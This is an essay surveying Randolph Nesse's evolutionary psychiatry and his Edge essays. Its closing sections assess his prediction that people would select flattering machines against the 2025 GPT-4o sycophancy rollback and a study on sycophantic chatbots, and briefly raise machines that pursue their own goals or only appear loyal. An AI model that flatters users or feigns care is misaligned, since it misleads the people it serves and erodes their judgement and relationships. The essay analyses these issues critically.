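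Random assignment rules out the explanation that people prone to guilt simply have more failures. But people who imagine a death report how they expect to feel, which they may have learned from films and funerals. The study is evidence against treating all depressive symptoms as one general reaction to stress. It fits the idea that natural selection matched symptoms to situations, but neither part of it measured whether crying after a loss or pessimism after a failure helps anybody, or whether it raised fitness in the past.

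In a 2015 paper, Eiko Fried and Nesse examined the symptoms of 3,703 outpatients diagnosed with major depression who had entered a large American treatment trial. They found 1,030 different combinations of symptoms. Of these, 501 occurred in only one patient each, and the most common accounted for 1.8 per cent of the sample.

Some of this variety is a matter of arithmetic, since even ten symptoms that are each present or absent allow 1,024 combinations. The result still casts doubt on the assumption that patients with the same total symptom score have the same condition. It is not direct evidence for or against an evolutionary explanation, because a disease with many causes would produce a similar spread, and so would a set of overlapping normal responses.

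### "Good Reasons for Bad Feelings"

Nesse brought these arguments together for general readers in *Good Reasons for Bad Feelings* (2019). He begins with psychiatrists' habit of treating symptoms as diseases. A doctor who sees a patient with a cough looks for a cause such as pneumonia or an allergy, but a psychiatrist can diagnose depression by counting symptoms, without asking what triggered them. Nesse thinks psychiatrists make this mistake because they have no agreed account of what normal emotions do.

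The book then moves from anxiety and mood to social life. Nesse relies on social selection, which arises because individuals choose one another as partners. People whom others prefer get better partners and more help, so selection favours generosity and also a painful concern with what others think. This concern may explain why a party can frighten someone as much as a cliff. The last part deals with sex and addiction. Plants make nicotine, caffeine and similar chemicals that deter animals from eating them. People have learned to concentrate these chemicals and take them in ways that act directly on the brain's learning mechanisms. Such drugs were not reliably available for most of human evolution, so people did not evolve protection against them.

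Schizophrenia is harder to explain because it is strongly heritable and reduces fitness, yet the genes that raise its risk persist. One of Nesse's suggestions is cliff-edged fitness, in which increasing a trait raises fitness up to a point, beyond which fitness falls sharply. As an invented example, suppose that a slight increase in the trait raises fitness by 2 per cent for those who stay short of the edge, but puts an extra 1 per cent of descendants over it, where they lose half their fitness. The average gain is about 2 per cent and the average loss about half a per cent, so selection will favour the increase even though a few more people will fall ill in every generation. This explanation does not require the illness itself to be beneficial, unlike claims that people with schizophrenia once prospered as shamans.

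Nobody has identified the trait. Language is one candidate, because the psychiatrist Tim Crow argued that humans may be vulnerable to psychosis because they evolved language. Most of the genetic evidence in Nesse's 2023 review also fits a simpler explanation, that harmful mutations arise about as fast as selection removes them. Thousands of variants each raise the risk very slightly, and those with larger effects are rarer, as expected if selection removes them faster. Researchers also found 75 places in the genome linked to both schizophrenia and intelligence, and 81 per cent of them were associated with lower cognitive performance. If selection did push a trait towards a fitness cliff, that trait was probably not general intelligence.

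Reviewers received the book warmly. In *Randolph M. Nesse, Good Reasons for Bad Feelings*, Austad (2020), a biologist who studies ageing, liked the fact that Nesse labels his hypotheses as hypotheses, and thought his account of drug addiction possibly the most sensible he had met. He also wanted the book to explain why mental disorders tend to begin early in life when most chronic diseases begin late, and why depression and autism show large sex differences, neither of which it does. His review appeared in the journal that Nesse's society sponsors, so its readers were already sympathetic. The *Economist* named the book one of its best of the year, and in the *Wall Street Journal* the evolutionary biologist David Barash suggested that it might become "the field's founding document".

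### The 2023 review and Wakefield's editorial

Nesse presented the book's argument to psychiatrists in a review in the June 2023 issue of *World Psychiatry*, the World Psychiatric Association's journal. The same issue carried an editorial on the review by Jerome Wakefield of New York University. EvMedReview's *New articles on evolutionary psychiatry* described the two articles as among the first overviews of the subject in a major psychiatric journal.

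Nesse often warns against treating diseases as adaptations, and much of the review applies that warning to his colleagues' work. One hypothesis is that the restless exercise of some people with anorexia evolved to move them away from famine. Nesse replies that these patients exercise to stay thin, not to find food, and that most studies of starving people report lethargy. He proposes instead that severe dieting sets off the body's protection against famine, which causes binges and raises the weight that the body tries to maintain. The person becomes more afraid of getting fat and diets harder. Most people return to their usual weight, but in some the cycle runs out of control.

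Nesse proposes that clinicians carry out a "review of social systems", modelled on the routine questions doctors ask about each organ. It covers six areas, abbreviated as SOCIAL: social resources, occupation, children and family, income, abilities, and love and sex. In each area, the clinician asks what the person has, wants and fears, and what stands in the way.

Wakefield (2023), in *The promise of evolutionary psychiatry*, sees the field's main value in separating disorder from normal distress. By his definition, a condition is a disorder only if it is harmful and an internal mechanism fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do. Grief hurts, but it is not a disorder if the mechanism behind it is working. Psychiatrists therefore need to know what the mechanisms are for, and Wakefield argues that only evolutionary psychiatry can give a scientifically defensible answer. He compares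 a list of symptoms to a car manual's page on an engine that won't start, where the possible causes include a dozen breakdowns but also an empty tank, which is not a breakdown.

Wakefield's definition of disorder depends on evolved functions, so he has reason to welcome a field that studies them, but he writes that its promise has "largely lain dormant". Nesse is less confident than Wakefield that a definition can settle what counts as a disorder. In a 2001 article, which he quoted to Aftab, he concluded that no single definition of disease will do everything people want it to.

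The field has grown since *Evolutionary psychiatry* (Abed and St John-Smith, 2016) described it as the interest of a few scattered psychiatrists. The paper announced a special interest group at Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists, and by Nesse's 2023 count the group had over 2,000 members. Nesse has meanwhile turned to engineering in a newer *PNAS Nexus* article with Guru Madhavan and Jay Labov, which compares the failures of bodies with those of machines and expands his list of reasons for vulnerability to ten. He now says that defences do not really belong on such a list, because they are useful responses and the failure of their controls is what needs explaining.

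Nesse thinks mood regulation can fail partly because a control system that responds strongly to small changes is less stable. He sees mania as the result of a mood system that is too sensitive. Most people feel an odd letdown after a triumph, and without it each success increases enthusiasm for the next until the system crashes. In 2025 he received the Friend of Darwin award from the National Center for Science Education, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution. The award recognises his work for evolution education more than any particular hypothesis about mental illness.

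### The matching problem

The most fundamental objection is one that the philosopher Subrena Smith raised against evolutionary psychology in 2019. *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* (Maung, 2024) applied it to mental disorders. To explain a present mental mechanism as an adaptation, a researcher must show that ancestral humans had a mechanism with the same effects, that the present one descends from it genetically, and that selection favoured the old one because of those effects.

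Biologists can study the heart's evolution using fossil hearts, related hearts in many other animals, and models of how efficiently a heart pumps. Thoughts leave no fossils, however, and brain tissue decays quickly. Chimpanzees and humans last shared an ancestor about six million years ago, and chimpanzees may be a poor guide to states that involve guilt or shame. Researchers also know too little about ancestral life to calculate how much a given mood would have helped or harmed our ancestors.

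Researchers also cannot assume that a mechanism found in every modern brain they study is ancient. People who can read have a region of the cortex that responds to written words, but writing is less than 6,000 years old, so the region must acquire this role as they learn to read. Maung thinks Nesse makes this kind of assumption about depression. Nesse observes that humiliation and entrapment often trigger depression today, and infers that it evolved to deal with such situations. The same observation would fit if depression were a by-product of another trait or a response that modern life creates.

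Nesse told Aftab that this line of thinking is "very abstract". He agreed that the hypotheses are very hard to test, but said that requiring direct access to the past would also rule out geology and cosmology. He referred critics to his ten questions for framing and testing hypotheses. The comparison is only partly fair, since geologists have rocks from the period they study.

A better reply is that the problem is much worse for some traits than for others. Many animals flee from predators, and an animal that fails to flee may be killed. Susan Mineka and her colleagues found that laboratory monkeys with no fear of snakes developed a lasting fear after seeing another monkey react fearfully to a snake just once, but did not learn to fear a flower in the same way. The evolutionary account of fear can therefore draw on evidence from other species, which the account of low mood largely lacks.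 Psychologists can test some predictions of the goal theory in living people, such as the prediction that mood follows the rate of progress toward a goal. But successful predictions would support only the theory's account of how mood works now, and several evolutionary histories could have produced such a system.

### The shortage of treatment trials

The complaint that Darwinian medicine changes little for patients applies to evolutionary psychiatry too, and Nesse again replies that it is a basic science, not a therapy. But he also writes that evolutionary explanations can improve care now. He reports that patients who learn that panic is a false alarm in a normal system stop seeing themselves as victims of a disease and work harder at frightening exercises. Adding this perspective to behaviour therapy and medication, he writes, "helps even more".

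In the review, Nesse bases these claims on clinical experience and cites no trials of the explanations themselves. Because the claims are about treatment, his own rule that clinical advice should come from trials applies to them. A suitable trial would give two groups of patients the same exposure therapy, explain the smoke detector principle to only one group, and count how many patients in each group finish the exercises and recover.

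## Essays for Edge and the question of thinking machines

Each year from 1998 to 2018, the literary agent John Brockman asked scientists and writers one question and published their short answers on his website, Edge. According to Edge (2018), he ended the series because he had run out of questions, and in the final year he asked contributors for "the last question".

Nesse's early answers were closely related to his medical work. In *Why is life so full of suffering?* (2001), he complained that many people had given up on that question as unanswerable and instead asked only how brain mechanisms work. His 2002 answer, which had the same title, split the question into four, beginning with why organisms can suffer at all. He later wrote about gossip, universities, genetics and computers, usually by asking what some process of selection would favour.

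### Truths that do not spread

In *Unspeakable Ideas* (2006), Nesse answered Brockman's annual question, "What is your dangerous idea?", by saying that he works hard to stop his ideas from becoming dangerous. Because he says bad feelings can be useful, he has had to restrain journalists who wanted to report that nobody should treat depression. Other people assume that Darwinian medicine supports eugenics. He tells them to read history, which shows how quickly people turned natural selection into an excuse for letting the poor starve.

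Nesse was more interested in ideas that endanger the person who expresses them. He meant ideas that are risky to express anywhere because of how human groups work, not just opinions that one group forbids. Memes, ideas that pass from person to person, spread when they are interesting and earn the teller some credit. Expressing an unspeakable idea harms the teller so much that the idea does not spread, even if it is true and important.

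As an experiment, Nesse suggested telling a keen fan of the local team, over a drink, that the team isn't very good and didn't deserve to win. A riskier version is to tell colleagues that a competitor has the better product because its people are smarter. He also thought some broader truths were unspeakable, such as that power-hungry men tend to become leaders and use the position for their own benefit.

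His last example was open selfishness. Anyone who announces "I will only do what benefits me" ruins their own social standing, whereas people who praise honesty and service win approval. Society therefore sounds more moral than it is. But Nesse thought selection, including people's choice of whom to associate with, then makes some of this apparent morality real.

Fans of the rival team would welcome the remark about the local team, so it seems to be taboo only within one group. Nesse could plausibly answer that every group punishes disloyalty, but then the danger lies in seeming disloyal rather than in any particular idea. His example about leaders is weaker, because historians and satirists have made careers of saying such things, and he allows comedians an exception when the subject is marriage. These truths do spread, though they may be slow to reach the groups they concern.

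### Clever people, experts and universities

In 2008 Nesse described three beliefs he had given up. In *Truth does not reside with smart university experts*, he wrote that he had once thought he could find out what was true by asking the cleverest people. But Linus Pauling was wrong about vitamin C, and around 1900 Lord Kelvin wrongly calculated from the cooling of the earth that there had not been enough time for evolution. Nesse concluded that clever people seem reliable partly because they are so convincing, even when they are wrong.

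He had also trusted specialists. They told people to eat margarine instead of butter, but the trans fats in margarine turned out to be worse. Doctors told women to take hormone replacement therapy to prevent heart attacks, but the therapy turned out to increase them. Nesse shuddered to think how many false beliefs he had confidently passed on to his patients.

His third lost belief was that truth had a special home in universities. He wrote that presidents and deans sincerely want new ideas, but faculty committees give most posts to people like themselves, and deans ask how much grant money a candidate will bring. Each step filters out some unusual work, though nobody intends it to. He called this "unintentional selection" and wanted new institutions that would avoid it.

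The economist Robin Hanson quoted the answer with approval in *Nesse on Academia*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and Nesse explained its background in a comment there. He was spending the year in Berlin, writing a book on why depression exists, and wanted to know whether stress hormones cause it. He read in review after review that the HPA axis, the hormone system he had studied in phobic patients, played an important part. But some of the original studies showed no difference between depressed people and others. He suspected that most of the reviewers were honest, but that after careers spent on stress they noticed the positive results and found the negative ones uninteresting.

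A paper on antidepressant trials had just shown how large such a bias can be. According to Nesse's figures, journals had published 37 of the 38 trials with positive results but had reported only 3 of the 36 negative trials as negative. A psychiatrist who read the journals conscientiously would have seen overwhelmingly positive results, even though the trials were split almost evenly.

Most of Nesse's examples are errors that other researchers, many of them experts at universities, found and corrected. These examples are a good reason to look at the evidence behind an expert's opinion, but they don't show that anyone else would have done better. Nesse also had a stake in his complaint about hiring, because universities had no obvious department for people who study why bodies are vulnerable to disease. He admitted in the comment that the piece was "somewhat intemperate" and that he was an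 expert at a university himself.

Nesse applied the lesson to his own field. Heart disease is a standard example of mismatch, and that same week he had decided to check whether hunter-gatherers really escape it, "as I and others have been saying for years". He reported that the evidence so far was "looking thin indeed".

### Why the body is not a machine

Brockman's question for 2009 was what would change everything. In *Recognizing That the Body Is Not a Machine* (2009), Nesse proposed abandoning the metaphor of the body as a machine. He granted that the metaphor had helped biology by freeing biologists from vitalism, the belief that living things run on a special life force, and getting them to look for parts and connections. But it also led them to expect a small number of parts, each with its own function.

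Nesse wrote that ten years earlier it had been reasonable to think researchers would find the genes that cause bipolar disorder. But they found no common variants with large effects. The risk may come from many different mutations, or from dozens of interacting genes with tiny effects.

He returned to the subject in *Natural Selection Is Simple, But The Systems It Shapes Are Unimaginably Complex* (2012). A machine has separate parts with specific functions, and most machines remain intact when switched off. Manufacturers build each copy from the same blueprint. An organism's parts have blurred boundaries and several functions each, and the organism survives only while thousands of subsystems keep working together. Serotonin, for example, is best known for its link with mood, but it also affects blood vessels, gut movement and bone formation.

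Height is a good example of the problem. Genetic differences account for about 80 per cent of the variation in human height, but the 180 places in the genome with the largest effects together accounted for only about 10 per cent, or about an eighth of the genetic contribution. Nesse argued that a complete diagram of the brain's components and their functions may similarly be impossible, because nobody designed the brain and it does not divide into components in the way a diagram requires.

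Nesse carefully distinguished this idea from the creationist claim that some organs are "irreducibly complex" and so could not have evolved. His own term, "indescribable complexity", meant that purely physical processes had produced systems too tangled for people to describe satisfactorily.

Nesse's claim goes further than the evidence, which shows that most traits do not have a few genes of their own and that tidy diagrams leave a lot out, but not that the systems are beyond description. A statistician can predict a trait from thousands of small effects without being able to diagram how they produce it, and whether that counts as understanding depends on what the reader finds satisfying. Nesse also still relies on engineering. A later passage on his website calls an engineering view of the body "essential", because selection works through constraints and trade-offs, but insists that evolved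 systems differ fundamentally from designed ones. These positions are compatible if biologists use engineers' methods for analysing failure and control without assuming that the body has neatly separated parts.

Nesse's contrast is between designed and evolved things rather than artificial and living ones, so software that evolved should become tangled in the same way. In 2015 he predicted that software would evolve, but he did not make this connection.

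### The argument about dogs

Nesse answered Edge's 2015 question, "What do you think about machines that think?", with *Will Thinking Machines Evolve To Be As Wonderful As Dogs?* (2015). He began by describing how online content spreads. Users post every imaginable image and story, and most of it is soon forgotten. Whatever catches attention gets reposted with small changes, and the versions that hold attention longest get reposted again, without anyone having to plan the result. He compared this process to snack food, which has become hard to resist because manufacturers keep making whatever sells.

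Nesse wrote that thinking machines are evolving too, and will change faster once software is "no longer designed, but instead evolves by selection among minor variations". He thought human preference would do the selecting and so shape what they become, at least until human brains evolve along with the machines. Because the machines that best satisfy people will develop further, he expected them to become "partners who fulfill our desires, for better or worse". He did not expect a singularity, a runaway improvement in machines that leaves people behind.

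Because people do not like a know-it-all as a partner, he thought that the cold, objective computer of science fiction, and any machine that nagged or boasted, would lose out to modest, polite machines that admired their users. Such a machine would support its owner's team. If the police stopped its owner for speeding, it would blame the police and apologise for having played fast music. Instead of contradicting a silly idea, it would suggest a better one so subtly that the owner would take the credit.

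Nesse thought people would then have to behave better to compete with these companions for one another's company. This prediction comes from his work on social selection, an idea he took from the insect biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard, as he explained in 80,000 Hours' *Randy Nesse on why evolution left us so vulnerable to depression*. Peahens prefer males with large tails, so large tails spread even though they burden the peacock. West-Eberhard pointed out that animals also choose social partners. In *Good Reasons for Bad Feelings*, Nesse used the choice of social partners to explain human generosity and social anxiety.

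Nesse uses social selection to explain why friendship is more than an exchange of favours. People are put off by someone who invites them to dinner only because they invited him first. If people prefer partners who care about them for their own sake, caring can increase reproductive success without being a calculation. In the Edge essay, he suggested that competition from machines might make this process "yet more intense". He had some doubts, because he already saw families sitting in one living room, each member absorbed in a separate virtual world.

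In the short run, Nesse thought dogs had the best chance of competing with computers. People have bred them for thousands of years to be loving, loyal and eager to play, and phones don't distract them. He also argued that people's deepest satisfactions come from "being appreciated for what we do" for others, and a dog needs its owner in a way that a helpful machine does not.

Nesse does not seem to have developed the argument since. None of the dozens of later talks, podcasts and articles listed on his website has a title about AI, and his long 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours had no section on it. He had written about the subject before, in a 1994 note called "Computer emotions and mental software".

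### How the predictions have fared

Nesse's prediction about flattery has held up well. One common method of training chatbots is close to what he described, although developers do not breed them. People choose the answers they prefer, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like those. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the model will tend to tell them so, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

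In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users heavily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt it was slightly off. The episode largely matched Nesse's expectation that human preferences would select for machines that flatter people.

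The withdrawal is harder to fit into his account, because users complained and the company overrode the ratings. He could reply that people dislike flattery only when they notice it, and he did predict that the successful machines would be subtle. But a theory that explains both the flattering update and its removal is hard to disprove. Better evidence would come from people who do not know which kind of model they are using.

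Nesse's argument depends on people preferring sycophantic answers. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her colleagues found evidence of this preference in a 2025 study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives, people rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

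The same experiments count against his hope that people will become kinder to compete with machines. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the quarrel. The experiments measured people's intentions after brief exchanges, while Nesse was writing about competition over a much longer period, so they don't settle the matter. But he did not consider that a flattering machine might make its user a worse friend.

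His claim about who does the selecting is too simple. Developers choose which versions to release, and businesses buy models to do particular jobs. A company that wants a model to find errors in its accounts has no use for one that praises them instead. Automatic tests also reward a correct proof or a working program regardless of how anyone feels about it. These pressures can produce a very capable machine with no charm, or one that is both capable and flattering.

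Even where users do the choosing, Nesse does not distinguish between what holds their attention and what they want on reflection. Online content spreads if it holds people's attention, and he says that many lives are overstuffed with it. He then says that the machines that succeed are those that "best satisfy" people. But someone can spend three hours a night with a companion program and wish they hadn't. Selection for time spent would favour that program, while selection for what users want on reflection would not. Nesse's phrase "for better or worse" allows for either result without indicating which to expect.

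His case for dogs may also be weaker than he thought. If people enjoy being needed, manufacturers can sell them machines that need care. The Tamagotchi, a Japanese digital pet of the 1990s, had to be fed and cleaned up after, and tens of millions of people bought one even though it was neither furry nor warm.

The essay's largest gap is that Nesse never discusses machines that pursue their own goals. He rejects the singularity by assuming that human preferences will keep determining which machines are selected, but people who fear runaway progress expect machines to take over much of the design of their successors. If that happens, what people find agreeable will matter less. Selection for pleasing behaviour also acts on what a machine does, and a machine might please people for reasons unrelated to caring about them.

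Nesse's account of morality suggests that people would have much more trouble telling real loyalty from loyal behaviour in a chatbot than in a human partner. He told 80,000 Hours that selfish people generally do badly, except in large places where they can get away with things and move on to another town. Social selection favours real loyalty because partners watch one another for years and can leave, whereas people who talk to a chatbot see only their own conversations with it.
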